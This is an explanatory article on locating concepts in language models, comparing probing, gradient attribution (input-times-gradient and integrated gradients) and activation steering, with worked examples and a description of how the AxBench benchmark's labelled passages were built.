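# Finding concepts in language models with gradient attribution, compared with probing and activation steering

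## What it means to find a concept in a language model

A language model is a program that takes in text and predicts how it will continue. To do this, it computes many numbers. Interpretability is the study of how such models arrive at their outputs, and researchers in the field try to connect those numbers with things people have words for. They use *concept* to mean a property of text that someone can describe in words and label as present or absent. References to rental services are one example, and the Golden Gate Bridge is another that is often used in the field.

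Consider a short passage:

> We left the car at the Presidio and walked out over the Golden Gate Bridge before the fog came in.

"Finding the bridge in the model" could mean at least three things. It could mean detecting whether the passage contains the concept, usually by training a *probe*, a simple classifier that takes the model's internal numbers as input. It could mean identifying which words led an existing classifier to give a positive result, which is *attribution*. Or it could mean changing the internal numbers to see whether the model starts writing about the bridge unprompted, which is *steering*. The distinction matters for gradient attribution because using it to detect concepts means using a tool designed for the second task to do the first.

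### From text to hidden representations

Software first cuts the text into *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. "Golden", "Gate" and "Bridge" might be one token each, while "Presidio" might be two or three. For each token, the model looks up a vector, which is a list of numbers, usually thousands of them. It then passes these vectors through a stack of layers.

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) describe the standard design in *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, a survey of interpretability methods. Each layer has two blocks. An attention block brings in information from other token positions (only earlier ones, in models that generate text), and a feed-forward block then works on each position separately. Both blocks add their output to the running vector and do not overwrite it. If $x^l$ is the state on entering layer $l$, then

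$$x^{l+1} = x^l + \text{attention}(x^l) + \text{feedforward}\big(x^l + \text{attention}(x^l)\big),$$

leaving out some rescaling steps. The vector that the model holds for one token at one layer is a *hidden representation*. A passage of 20 tokens has 20 of them at every layer.

Attention moves information between positions, so a token's hidden representation can reflect other tokens too. The vector at "Bridge" can encode that "Golden Gate" came before it, and the vector at a later word such as "fog" may still contain information about the bridge. A detector for the bridge that gives "fog" a high score is therefore not obviously wrong, even though the word is about weather.

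Most of the methods compared here also assume that a concept corresponds to a direction in the space of hidden representations, so that moving along it means more of the concept. This is the linear representation hypothesis. In the classic example, the vector for "king" minus the vector for "queen" roughly equals the vector for "man" minus the vector for "woman". The hypothesis holds well enough to be useful for many concepts, but not for all. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) collects counterexamples, such as days of the week, which some models arrange in a circle.

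How well a probe finds a concept can depend on details that look trivial. Lee and colleagues recount a 2023 experiment by Nanda and colleagues on a small model trained on records of the board game Othello. Linear probes distinguished black discs from white ones with only 62–75% accuracy. When the experimenters relabelled the same discs as "mine" and "yours", accuracy rose to 99% at one of the middle layers. Lee and colleagues conclude that a claim about a linear concept has a definite meaning only once one has specified the model, the place in the model, the definition of the concept and the dataset. The same caution applies to any claim that a method found a concept such as the Golden Gate Bridge.

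### Is the concept in the passage?

To build a probe, researchers run labelled passages through the model, store the hidden representations and train a small classifier on them without changing the model. The classifier is usually linear, which means its score is the dot product of the hidden representation $h$ and a learned direction $w$. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora et al., 2025), a benchmark of methods for detecting and steering concepts, defines a detector more generally as any function from a hidden representation to a number for how strongly the concept is present. Its labels apply to whole passages, so it combines the token scores into one passage score by taking their maximum or mean, a step called *pooling*.

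Whether a concept is present is a fact about the text, so in principle you can check it without a language model. For the passage above, searching for the string "Golden Gate Bridge" would be enough. That search would miss "the orange towers over the strait", but a detector that uses hidden representations might catch it.

Researchers commonly grade detectors by *AUROC*, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which plots true alarms against false alarms. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen positive passage scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one, with ties counting half. Suppose two detectors score the same six passages, three of which contain the bridge.

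| Passage | Bridge present? | Detector A | Detector B |
|---|---|---|---|
| A walk over the Golden Gate Bridge | yes | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| The toll on the Golden Gate | yes | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| The orange towers over the strait | yes | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| An evening of bridge, the card game | no | 0.7 | 0.9 |
| A soup recipe | no | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| Instructions for a tax form | no | 0.2 | 0.5 |

Pairing each positive with each negative gives nine pairs. Detector A scores the positive higher in all but one, the orange towers against the card game, so its AUROC is 8/9, or 0.89. Detector B scores the positive higher in only two, the walk against the recipe and the walk against the tax form, so its AUROC is 2/9, or 0.22.

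Guessing gives 0.5 on average, so Detector B does worse than guessing. It ranks the passages mostly backwards, but a backwards ranking still contains information. Multiplying all its scores by −1 raises the AUROC to 0.78, although flipping the sign after looking at the labels is in effect training on them. With only six passages, the low score could also be luck, since four of the twenty possible orders of three positives and three negatives score 2/9 or lower. An average well below 0.5 over hundreds of concepts is much harder to attribute to chance and needs an explanation.

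AUROC needs no cut-off between "present" and "absent", which makes it convenient for comparing methods whose scores run on different scales. But it does not account for how rare the concept is. If only one passage in a thousand mentions the bridge, most of the passages flagged by a detector with a high AUROC can still be false alarms.

### Which tokens made a classifier say so?

Suppose a classifier labels the passage "bridge present". Attribution scores each token by how much it contributed to that label. Gradients provide these scores with the least computation.

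A gradient describes how a function's output responds to small changes in its input. If raising one entry of the hidden representation at "Bridge" by 0.01 raises the classifier's output by 0.03, the output has a sensitivity of 3 to that entry. The gradient is the list of these sensitivities, one per entry. Write $F$ for the classifier's output, $h$ for the hidden representation and $\Delta$ for a small change to it. Then

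$$F(h+\Delta) - F(h) \approx \nabla F(h)\cdot\Delta .$$

The approximation is good near $h$ but can fail badly further away. One common failure is *saturation*, in which the output has levelled off. Many classifiers end in a sigmoid, an S-shaped function that turns a raw score into a probability $p$ and has slope $p(1-p)$. The slope falls from 0.25 at $p = 0.5$ to about 0.001 at $p = 0.999$. If a passage names the bridge three times and the classifier is already at 0.999, a small change to any one mention hardly moves the output, so the gradient at each mention is close to zero even though the mentions are the whole reason for the answer. The two methods that matter most here are input-times-gradient, which multiplies the gradient by the input vector, and integrated gradients, which averages the gradient along a path from a neutral starting point, partly to get around saturation.

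Researchers developed attribution largely for image and text classifiers. When a classifier labelled a photograph "ship", for example, its builders wanted to know whether the hull or the water had led to that label. The label was the classifier's own output, so it was clear what needed explaining. Zhang and colleagues trace the gradient scores now in use to papers from 2016 and 2017.

There were two good reasons to extend gradient attribution to language models. First, a language model is differentiable throughout, so the same calculation works for input tokens, single neurons and whole attention heads. Second, the method takes little compute, because a single backward pass yields gradients for all components, whereas testing whether each one matters by removing it takes a separate run per component. More recently, *Circuit Tracing* goes beyond ranking tokens and describes "attribution graphs"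 that lay out the individual steps of a model's computation on a prompt.

An attribution score always explains the chosen output. Suppose a classifier is trained to detect mentions of a bridge, and every positive passage in its training set also mentions San Francisco. The classifier might well respond to "Presidio", and a faithful attribution would then rank "Presidio" highest. That ranking would describe the classifier correctly but would be a poor guide to where the passage mentions the bridge.

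### Does changing the internal state make the model write about it?

Steering changes a model's hidden representations while it generates text. The simplest form adds a fixed *steering vector* $w$ to the representations at some layer, $h \leftarrow h + \alpha w$, where $\alpha$ sets the strength. This relies on the assumption that the model encodes a concept as one direction. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) explains that, if so, pushing along that direction gives direct control over the concept. By knowing where the assumption fails, we can judge how far to rely on that control.

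The best-known demonstration used a direction from a sparse autoencoder. A *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) is a small network that researchers train on a model's hidden representations without any concept labels. Its encoder turns a representation into a much longer list of numbers, most of them zero, and its decoder approximately rebuilds the representation from that list as a weighted sum of directions. Training penalises both errors in the rebuilt representation and activity in the list, which pushes the network to describe each representation with a few active entries, or *features*. After training, a person or another model looks at the texts that activate a feature most and names it. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained three SAEs on the middle layer of Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet. The largest had about 34 million features, and on average fewer than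 300 were active on any one token.

One of those features responded to the Golden Gate Bridge, including in the opening sentences of Wikipedia articles in Chinese, Russian and Greek. When Templeton and colleagues held the feature at ten times its normal maximum, the model began to identify itself as the bridge. Anthropic put a version of this modified model online for 24 hours. It would recommend driving across the bridge and paying the toll when users asked how to spend ten dollars.

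### Why success at one need not mean success at another

Detection and steering both seemed to work for the bridge feature, but Templeton and colleagues treated them as two claims with separate evidence. The first is that the concept is reliably present in the text when the feature is active, and the second is that intervening on the feature changes the model's behaviour accordingly. They made this distinction explicit with another feature, which responded to bugs in code. This did not show that the feature affected what the model wrote, so they turned it up on correct code, and the model produced an invented error message.

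The bridge feature's name fits its strongest activations better than its weaker ones. *Scaling Monosemanticity* reports that the strongest activations are nearly all references to the bridge, while weaker ones include other landmarks and similar bridges. *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* objects that most of the time the feature is active, the text has nothing to do with the bridge. A feature like this can be a mediocre detector of a concept even if it is excellent for steering.

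A direction can also detect a concept well but steer poorly. For example, passages about the bridge might shift two entries of the hidden representation, only one of which later layers use. If the unused entry is less noisy, a probe will put most of its weight on it. The probe will then detect the concept almost perfectly, but adding its direction during generation will do almost nothing. Zhang and colleagues summarize the general point as "decodability is not causality". In AxBench, the linear probe averaged an AUROC of 0.940 at detection but a steering score of 0.098 on a scale from 0 to 2. Lee and colleagues report a result by Park and colleagues that unifies measuring a concept with a probe and modifying it with a steering vector, given a suitable choice of geometry. However, that result covers only the last layer, and people mostly probe and steer in the middle layers.

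Gradient attribution can rank features very differently from how active they are. Templeton and colleagues gave Claude 3 Sonnet a sentence to complete about the capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball, and ranked the active features by how much removing each one changed the model's preference for "Sacramento" over "Albany". The ten features with the largest effects included three of the ten most active features and eight of the ten with the highest gradient attribution. The feature for the Los Angeles Lakers, Bryant's team, was among the five with the largest effects but only 70th by activity. When the sentence was about the team's biggest rival instead, the features for California and Los Angeles lost most of their influence. This is one prompt, which Templeton and colleagues call somewhat cherry-picked, so the exact counts should not be given much weight. The example does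 illustrate that gradients are good for picking out the few active features that affect a particular output.

Detection, by contrast, needs a score that is high whenever the bridge is in the passage, whether or not any output depends on it at that moment. Sensitivity also shrinks as the classifier's output nears certainty, which makes it an odd score for ranking passages. This may partly explain why both gradient methods averaged an AUROC below 0.5 when Wu and colleagues pooled gradient scores to judge each passage.

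## How input-times-gradient and integrated gradients compute a score

Both methods take a single number, the classifier's output $F$, and divide it among the tokens of a passage. If the classifier is linear, with $F(x) = w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + c$, then $x_1$ contributes $w_1x_1$ and $x_2$ contributes $w_2x_2$. Most people check these products first when debugging such a model. A neural network has no fixed weight for each feature, but at any input it has a gradient with respect to each feature. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), who introduced integrated gradients in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, treat this gradient as the natural substitute for the weights. They accept gradient times input as a reasonable starting point and then show where it fails.

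### Input-times-gradient

Let $h_t$ be the vector at token $t$, with $d$ entries, and let $h$ stand for all the vectors of the passage together. The input-times-gradient (I×G) score of token $t$ is

$$\text{I×G}_t = h_t\cdot\nabla_{h_t}F(h) = \sum_{k=1}^{d} h_{t,k}\,\frac{\partial F}{\partial h_{t,k}} .$$

Adding the products for all $d$ entries of the vector gives the token a single score. A positive score means the token raised the output, and a negative score means it lowered the output.

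The formula follows from the approximation $F(h+\Delta)-F(h)\approx\nabla F(h)\cdot\Delta$. Suppose we want to know what would happen if the vector at token $t$ were all zeros. The change is then $\Delta=-h_t$ at that token and nothing elsewhere, so

$$F(h)-F(h\text{ with }h_t=0)\;\approx\; h_t\cdot\nabla_{h_t}F(h).$$

I×G therefore estimates how far the output would fall if the token's vector were erased, which is how Zhang and colleagues motivate it. The estimate can be inaccurate because erasing a vector is not a small change. The derivation also shows that I×G does have a reference point, which is zero. *A Unified Taylor Framework for Revisiting Attribution Methods* (2020) classifies it as a first-order attribution from a zero baseline input.

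*Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues, 2017) uses an example of two investments to explain why the gradient is multiplied by the input. A model predicts total capital in ten years as $1.05x_1+10x_2$, where $x_1$ and $x_2$ are the amounts invested, and the investor has put \$100,000 into the first and \$1,000 into the second. The gradients are 1.05 and 10, so the next dollar should go into the second investment. But multiplying each gradient by the amount invested shows that the first investment accounts for \$105,000 of the final capital and the second for only \$10,000. Attribution needs this product because it measures how much the present input contributes to the output, whereas the gradient alone measures the effect of a further change.

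### Saturation

Sundararajan and colleagues show the main defect of I×G with a function of one variable,

$$f(x)=1-\text{ReLU}(1-x),$$

where $\text{ReLU}(z)$ is $z$ if $z$ is positive and 0 otherwise. Below $x=1$ the function equals $x$, and from there on it stays at 1. At $x=2$ the output is 1 and the gradient is 0, so I×G gives $2\times0=0$. Yet $f(0)=0$, and $x$ is the only variable there is. The whole output is due to $x$, and $x$ gets no credit for any of it.

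Similarly, the output of a confident bridge classifier depends on the word "Bridge" mainly at scaled-down versions of the input, so the gradient at the real input misses this dependence.

### Integrated gradients

Integrated gradients (IG) collects the gradient along the whole way from a baseline input $h'$ to the real input $h$. The route is a straight line, on which $\alpha=0$ is the baseline input and $\alpha=1$ the real one. Write the output along this line as

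$$g(\alpha)=F\big(h'+\alpha(h-h')\big).$$

By the chain rule, its rate of change is a sum with one term per token:

$$g'(\alpha)=\sum_t (h_t-h'_t)\cdot\nabla_{h_t}F\big(h'+\alpha(h-h')\big).$$

The fundamental theorem of calculus says that integrating $g'$ from 0 to 1 gives $g(1)-g(0)$, which is $F(h)-F(h')$. Since $h_t-h'_t$ does not depend on $\alpha$, it can come out of the integral, and the part that belongs to token $t$ is its IG score:

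$$\text{IG}_t=(h_t-h'_t)\cdot\int_0^1\nabla_{h_t}F\big(h'+\alpha(h-h')\big)\,d\alpha,\qquad \sum_t\text{IG}_t=F(h)-F(h').$$

This proof follows the survey *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026), with the entries grouped by token. The integral is the average gradient along the line. In the saturation example, the gradient is 1 over the first half of the line from 0 to 2 and 0 over the second half, so the average is ½. Multiplying by the distance of 2 gives a score of 1, which is the full output.

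For a real network nobody can solve the integral by hand, so software evaluates the gradient at $m$ evenly spaced points and averages:

$$\text{IG}_t\approx(h_t-h'_t)\cdot\frac1m\sum_{k=1}^{m}\nabla_{h_t}F\Big(h'+\tfrac{k}{m}(h-h')\Big).$$

With $m=1$, the only point is the real input. If the baseline is also zero, the formula becomes I×G, so one can think of I×G as IG with a single step. In the saturation example, five steps put two points on the slope and three on the plateau, which gives a score of $2\times\tfrac25=0.8$.

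### Two tokens worked through

Suppose a classifier for the Golden Gate Bridge uses only two numbers from a passage, $a$ at the token "Bridge" and $b$ at the token "fog":

$$F=\text{sigmoid}(3a+b-1),\qquad a=2,\quad b=0.5 .$$

The raw score is $6+0.5-1=5.5$, and the output is 0.996. The slope of the sigmoid there is $0.996\times0.004\approx0.00405$. By the chain rule, the gradient with respect to $a$ is three times this slope, and the gradient with respect to $b$ equals the slope. I×G therefore gives $2\times3\times0.00405\approx0.024$ to "Bridge" and $0.5\times0.00405\approx0.002$ to "fog".

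For IG from zero, the raw score runs from −1 to 5.5, a distance of 6.5. The average slope over that range is the rise in output divided by the distance:

$$\frac{\text{sigmoid}(5.5)-\text{sigmoid}(-1)}{6.5}=\frac{0.996-0.269}{6.5}\approx0.112 .$$

"Bridge" gets a score of $6\times0.112\approx0.671$ and "fog" gets $0.5\times0.112\approx0.056$. The scores sum to 0.727, the difference between the output on this passage and the output at zero. The discrete sum approaches these values as follows.

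| Steps | "Bridge" | "fog" | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (I×G) | 0.024 | 0.002 | 0.026 |
| 2 | 0.271 | 0.023 | 0.294 |
| 10 | 0.610 | 0.051 | 0.661 |
| 50 | 0.659 | 0.055 | 0.714 |
| Exact integral | 0.671 | 0.056 | 0.727 |

In every row "Bridge" scores twelve times as high as "fog". The sigmoid acts on a weighted sum, so its slope multiplies the scores of all tokens in the passage by the same factor. Saturation is therefore harmless if you only want to know which token mattered most, but it can mislead you when you compare passages. For a second passage that does not mention the bridge, with $a=0$ and $b=0.5$, the classifier outputs 0.378, where the sigmoid is steep, and the I×G score of "fog" is 0.118. If a passage's score is its highest token score, the passage without the bridge (0.118) scores higher than the passage with it (0.024), although the classifier ranked them correctly.

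IG from zero does not have this problem, since it gives the second passage 0.109 against 0.671. Saturation at the real input may therefore explain I×G's below-chance result on AxBench, but IG's result needs another explanation.

### What the axioms rule out

Sundararajan and colleagues justified IG with axioms, which are properties that any attribution method should have, because they could not find an empirical test they trusted. If deleting an image's highest-scoring pixels hardly changes the classifier's output, the attribution may be wrong. But the model may also be behaving oddly, or the damaged image may be unlike anything in the training data.

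*Sensitivity* requires that if the real input and the baseline input differ in only one feature and produce different outputs, that feature gets a nonzero score. Plain gradients and I×G both violate this, as the saturation example shows. So do two older methods for image networks, deconvolution and guided backpropagation, which pass a signal back through a ReLU only if that ReLU is on at the real input.

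*Implementation invariance* requires that two networks with the same output for every possible input also get the same scores. Gradients have this property because they depend only on the function that the network computes. The axiom excludes DeepLIFT and layer-wise relevance propagation, two methods that hand the output back layer by layer and replace the gradient at each nonlinear unit with a ratio of finite differences. Sundararajan and colleagues compare these two networks:

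$$\text{ReLU}\big(\text{ReLU}(x_1)-1-\text{ReLU}(x_2)\big)\quad\text{and}\quad\text{ReLU}\big(\text{ReLU}(x_1-1)-\text{ReLU}(x_2)\big).$$

They compute the same function. At $x_1=3$, $x_2=1$, with a baseline input of zero, IG gives 1.5 and −0.5 for both. DeepLIFT gives 1.5 and −0.5 for the first but 2 and −1 for the second. Such differences would be awkward in practice, since two training runs can end with different parameters for the same function. The axiom does not cover the more common case in which two runs end with slightly different functions, and IG scores can differ between those.

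*Completeness* requires the scores to add up to $F(h)-F(h')$. I×G fails this in the two-token example, where its scores add up to 0.026 instead of 0.727. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) explains that the axiom is appealing because it gives the size and sign of a score a meaning. With completeness, a score of 0.671 represents 0.671 units of the classifier's output, rather than only ranking above or below other scores.

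For IG, completeness also guarantees sensitivity. If the two inputs differ in only one feature, every other feature has $h-h'=0$ and scores zero, so the changed feature receives the whole difference in output. As Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn (2022) point out in *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method*, this does not hold for attribution methods in general, although Sundararajan and colleagues state it as if it did. A method could assign the whole difference to a feature that never changed, and its scores would still satisfy completeness.

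Because of completeness, the IG scores of all tokens in a passage sum to the classifier's output minus its output at the baseline input. If the baseline output is the same for every passage, the summed scores rank passages exactly as the classifier does, so using them as a detector adds nothing to using the classifier directly. Taking the mean only divides the sum by the number of tokens. Taking the maximum does produce a new ranking, but that ranking depends on how IG splits the total among tokens, which completeness does not constrain.

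### When the two methods agree

If $F$ is linear, so that $F(h)=\sum_t w_t\cdot h_t+c$, the gradient with respect to $h_t$ is $w_t$ everywhere. The average of a constant is that constant, so

$$\text{IG}_t=(h_t-h'_t)\cdot w_t .$$

With $h'=0$ this is $h_t\cdot w_t$, which is also the I×G score. Ancona and colleagues prove more broadly that DeepLIFT, relevance propagation and removing one feature at a time all give the same scores as these two methods on a linear model. They also found that all the methods gave equivalent results on a very shallow, nearly linear classifier of film reviews, apparently because each word contributed independently of its neighbours.

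A linear probe with direction $w$ scores each token by $w\cdot h_t$. If we train a linear classification head on the sum of the hidden representations and apply either gradient method to its raw score, each token again gets $w\cdot h_t$, which the probe computes directly. Gradient attribution can therefore differ from a linear probe, for better or worse, only if the computation between the hidden representations and the output is nonlinear.

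I×G and integrated gradients agree whenever $F$ is linear, but they can also agree when it is nonlinear. In a ReLU network without bias terms, doubling every input doubles the output, and the gradient stays the same along the line from zero to the input. Averaging the gradient along that line doesn't change it, even if the network is nonlinear in other directions. Sarpong and Commey write that I×G is complete only when $F$ is linear, but this network is a counterexample, as the equivalences that Ancona and colleagues prove already imply.

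The two methods give different scores when the gradient changes along the line, and the I×G scores can then add up to too much or too little. Saturation makes the total too small. The total is too large in the example with $x_1=3$ and $x_2=1$, where the function is flat for the first half of the line and rises only in the second. I×G gives 3 and −1, which add up to 2, although the output is 1. Products can also make the total too large. For $F=x_1x_2$ at (1, 1), I×G gives each variable 1, which adds up to twice the output, while IG gives each ½. Language models compute many products, because an attention block multiplies the information from each position by a weight that itself depends on the text.

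Taimeskhanov and Garreau (2025), in *Feature Attribution from First Principles*, bound how far a method's scores can differ from the gradient-based ones for smooth functions whose inputs lie between 0 and 1. If the method is complete and linear in $F$, gives zero to features that $F$ ignores, and changes only moderately when $F$ changes a little, the difference is at most $\tfrac12LdM$, where $M$ is the greatest curvature of $F$, $d$ is the number of inputs, and $L$ is the method's responsiveness to changes in $F$. They take this as evidence that such methods are all variations on I×G. That seems right for a nearly linear function. But for hidden representations with thousands of entries, the factor $d$ makes the bound so loose that we can learn little from it about how close IG and I×G will be on a given passage.

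### Hidden representations in place of word embeddings

Sundararajan and colleagues attributed outputs to word embeddings, the vectors that enter a text model's first layer. One of their models classified questions by the type of answer required. IG correctly identified "how many" as a sign that the answer is a number. It also showed that the model treated the name "charles" as a sign of a yes/no question because of a chance pattern in the training data. These results are easy to interpret because each embedding depends only on its own token.

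Both formulas also work on hidden representations, because the derivation doesn't require the vectors to be embeddings. If we split the network at some layer, the lower part $H$ turns embeddings $x$ into hidden representations $h=H(x)$, and the upper part $G$ turns those into the output. The formulas then use $G$ in place of $F$. Zhang and colleagues also list applications to single neurons and attention heads. For example, one group used IG to find the neurons that process information in the prompt when it conflicts with what the model learned in training, then reweighted those neurons so that the model would rely on the prompt instead.

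The meaning of a score depends on the layer where it is computed. Attention can carry information about the bridge to the position of "fog", so a high score there can correctly measure the influence of the vector at that position but mislead readers about the influence of the word "fog" itself.

There are also two ways to integrate at a hidden layer, and they can disagree. The direct way draws the straight line between two sets of hidden representations. The other, called *conductance*, draws the straight line between two sets of embeddings, runs every point through $H$, and integrates along the resulting curve in hidden space:

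$$\text{conductance of unit }j=\int_0^1\frac{\partial G}{\partial H_j}\,\frac{dH_j}{d\alpha}\,d\alpha .$$

Suppose one input $x$ goes from 0 to 1, the hidden units are $H_1=x$ and $H_2=x^2$, and the output is $H_1H_2$. The direct method integrates the gradient along the straight line from (0, 0) to (1, 1) in hidden space and gives each unit a score of ½. Conductance follows the curve that the hidden units trace as $x$ increases, and gives $\int x^2dx=\tfrac13$ to the first unit and $\int x\cdot2x\,dx=\tfrac23$ to the second. Both pairs of scores add up to 1. The advantage of conductance is that the lower layers produce every point on its path from some embedding, though not necessarily from a real text. The direct method may pass through hidden representations that no input would produce, but it takes less computation because it doesn't go back through the lower layers.

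### What each method costs

A *forward pass* runs the network from input to output, and a *backward pass* runs from the output back to the input and computes the gradients for all tokens at once. I×G needs one of each, whatever the length of the passage, and IG with $m$ steps needs $m$ of each. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually brought the sum within 5% of its target, but they used 100 to 1,000 for a translation system because that network was highly nonlinear.

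Captum, a library of attribution methods for the PyTorch framework, uses 50 steps and a zero baseline input by default. It also processes all steps in one batch by default, so 16 passages become 800 inputs in memory at once. Its default points follow the Gauss–Legendre rule, which chooses unevenly spaced points and their weights to integrate smooth curves accurately. In the two-token example, three such points give a sum of 0.708, which is closer to the exact 0.727 than the sum from ten even steps. Captum can also return the gap between the sum of the scores and $F(h)-F(h')$. This gap measures only how accurately the software computed the integral, and a large one means that there were too few steps. On the function with $x_1=3$ and $x_2=1$, Captum's *Integrated Gradients* documentation reports scores of 1.5 and −0.5 with a gap of about 0.00001.

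I×G takes less computation than removing parts of the input one by one, but IG can take more. For a passage of 20 tokens, removing one token at a time takes 21 forward passes, while IG at Captum's default takes 50 forward and 50 backward passes. IG takes less computation than removal when there are many more items to score than steps, as with thousands of neurons.

The amount of computation depends at least as much on where the gradient stops. If the classification head takes in hidden representations from layer 20 and attribution stops at those representations, the language model runs forward once and all 50 steps go through only the small head. Attribution to the word embeddings would also send every step through 20 layers of the model. A linear probe also needs one forward pass through the language model, then one dot product per token and no backward pass.

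### The case for the straight path, and its limits

The proof of completeness works for any smooth path from $h'$ to $h$. A method that integrates gradients along such a path is called a *path method*, and IG is the path method that uses a straight line. To justify the straight line, Sundararajan and colleagues first argue that only path methods satisfy completeness, implementation invariance and two further axioms: a variable that $F$ ignores gets a score of zero, and the scores for a weighted sum of two networks are the same weighted sum of their scores. They then show that the straight line is the only single path that always treats interchangeable variables alike.

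The first step has a gap because it relies on a theorem from economics about dividing a project's cost among its participants, which assumes that costs never fall as demand grows and that nobody's share is negative. Classifier outputs can fall as well as rise, and attribution scores can be negative. Lundstrom and colleagues construct a method that satisfies all four axioms but is not an average of the paths the theorem allows, because its path doubles back on itself. They then restore the result by adding an axiom that no score may be negative if $F$ never falls as the input moves from $h'$ towards $h$. This axiom seems reasonable, so the gap is minor.

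The second step holds only for single paths. *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (2019) notes that an average over several paths can also treat interchangeable variables alike. The best-known such average is the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint payoff. It takes every possible order of the features, switches them one by one from baseline to real value, and gives each feature its mean effect. Sundararajan and colleagues compare it with IG on $\min(x_1,x_2)$ at $x_1=1$, $x_2=3$. Along the straight line from zero, $x_1$ is always the smaller variable, so IG gives it the whole output of 1. The Shapley value gives each variable ½. They concede that a preference for either answer is "somewhat subjective". Their practical argument is stronger, since exact Shapley values for just 20 tokens involve about $2.4\times10^{18}$ orders.

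Apollo Research's *Interpretability* post on integrated gradients, which explains the team's use of IG between hidden layers, adds an argument for the straight-line path that suits language models. A hidden layer has no natural set of axes, so we can rotate them until the whole vector $h$ lies along the first. The other coordinates are then zero at both the real input and the zero baseline input, so they should get no credit. Only the straight line guarantees this, because any other path leaves the first axis and can give credit to a coordinate that is zero at both ends. The proof sketch relies on the same borrowed theorem and needs the same repair, but the intuition is sound. The team also acknowledges that it had no principled way to choose the baseline input.

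Not everyone accepts that attributions should satisfy completeness. One commenter on Apollo Research's post argued that nobody needs the property, and saw no reason to care about the gradient near the baseline input. The reply was that attributions need some normalisation to count as attributions. *Influence-Directed Explanations for Deep Convolutional Networks* (2018) objects on different grounds. Game theory has two established measures of a player's power, only one of which is complete, and the appropriate measure depends on how independently the players act, so completeness would be a modelling decision rather than a rational requirement.

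The more serious problem is that completeness fixes the sum of the scores but not how it is divided among the features. Ancona and colleagues explain that one number per feature does not have enough degrees of freedom to describe how features interact. Suppose a classifier, $F=x_1x_2$, responds only when "Golden" and "Gate" are both present, and a passage contains both. If the baseline input removes both words, IG gives each ½. If the baseline input keeps "Golden" and removes only "Gate", IG gives "Golden" 0 and "Gate" 1, as Sarpong and Commey show with the same function. Both splits satisfy completeness, and each is correct for its own baseline. But a detector that scores the passage by its highest token score returns ½ in the first case and 1 in the second, for the same text and the same classifier.

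## Preparing labelled passages and the classifier that gradients start from

Both formulas start from a classifier output $F$, but a language model has no such output for the Golden Gate Bridge. At each position, Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google, produces about 256,000 scores, one for each possible next token. Each score has its own gradient, so someone has to choose a single number to differentiate.

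Attribution software leaves this choice to the user. According to its documentation, the version of IG from Seldon, a maker of machine-learning software, requires a target class whenever a model has more than one output. The target can be either the true class or the class that the classifier predicts. A detector has to use the same output, "bridge present", for every passage. It can't use the true class, because that is what it is supposed to find out. If it used the predicted class, which varies from passage to passage, a high score would mean evidence for the bridge in one passage and evidence against it in the next.

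That output can be a raw score or the probability a sigmoid computes from it. The probability's gradient shrinks when the sigmoid saturates, so I×G can rank passages differently depending on which output is used. *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* (2021) tested such settings on text classifiers with lexical shortcuts, which are words that reveal the label, and counted how many of those words each method ranked at the top. Using probabilities instead of raw scores could change a method's performance significantly, and some configurations that earlier work had dismissed did better than the recommended ones.

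To get an output for a concept, researchers train a *classification head* on labelled passages. This small network predicts from the language model's hidden representations whether the concept is present.

### Where AxBench's passages come from

Wu and colleagues took the concepts for AxBench from lists that accompany sparse autoencoders (SAEs) for the Gemma models. Neuronpedia, a public website about SAE features, publishes a short description of each feature, most of them written by OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo or GPT-4o-mini. Using these lists made the comparison with SAEs fair, since every concept was one that some SAE feature supposedly represented. However, the concepts vary widely in breadth. Some are specific enough to test, such as "references to rental services and associated equipment", while others, such as "statements about the nature and condition of entities", could apply to much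 of English prose.

The benchmark has a separate list of 500 concepts for each of four sites: layers 10 and 20 of Gemma-2-2B, and layers 20 and 31 of Gemma-2-9B. GPT-4o-mini assigned each concept to one of three genres. Depending on the site, 63–72% of the concepts are about ordinary text, 21–28% about code and 7–9% about mathematics.

Each method can use up to 144 training passages per concept, half of them positive. To make a positive passage, Wu and colleagues drew an instruction from a pool and had GPT-4o-mini answer it while including the concept. They told it to do so even if the answer became less coherent, and to avoid words from the concept's description where possible. The passage consists of the instruction and the answer, which average about 17 and 102 tokens in the training set. The pool contains general instructions, Python tasks and school mathematics problems, with 1,000 of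 each for training and another 1,000 for testing.

A positive label therefore shows only what GPT-4o-mini was asked to write. The label is wrong if the model ignored the request or hinted at the concept too faintly for any reader to notice.

The Gemma model under study generated the negative passages by answering instructions without any prompting about concepts. All 500 concepts share these negatives. The training set at each site has 36,216 passages, which is consistent with 72 positives for each concept plus only 216 negatives, or 72 per genre. Sharing negatives helps keep the cost down, which Wu and colleagues put at less than a cent per concept for generating a dataset. But with so many concepts, some negatives will contain a concept they are labelled as lacking. For example, some surely contain statements about the nature and condition of entities, so the classifier for that concept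 is trained on passages wrongly labelled as negative.

### Hard negatives

Wu and colleagues describe about 72 test passages per concept, although their totals of roughly 38,000 per site work out to 76 per concept. Unlike the training set, the test set also contains *hard negatives*, which are passages that use a word associated with the concept in an unrelated sense, like the card-game passage in the earlier table of two detectors.

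GPT-4o-mini also carried out most of the steps for making hard negatives. It first listed up to ten common words related to the concept, or none if the concept was too broad or too technical. For each word, it gave another common meaning and checked that this meaning did not overlap with the concept. Finally, it answered an instruction, using the word in its other sense in the middle of the answer and not mentioning the concept. For the AxBench concept "Terms related to root in mathematical contexts", a hard negative might be an answer about gardening that mentions the root of a plant.

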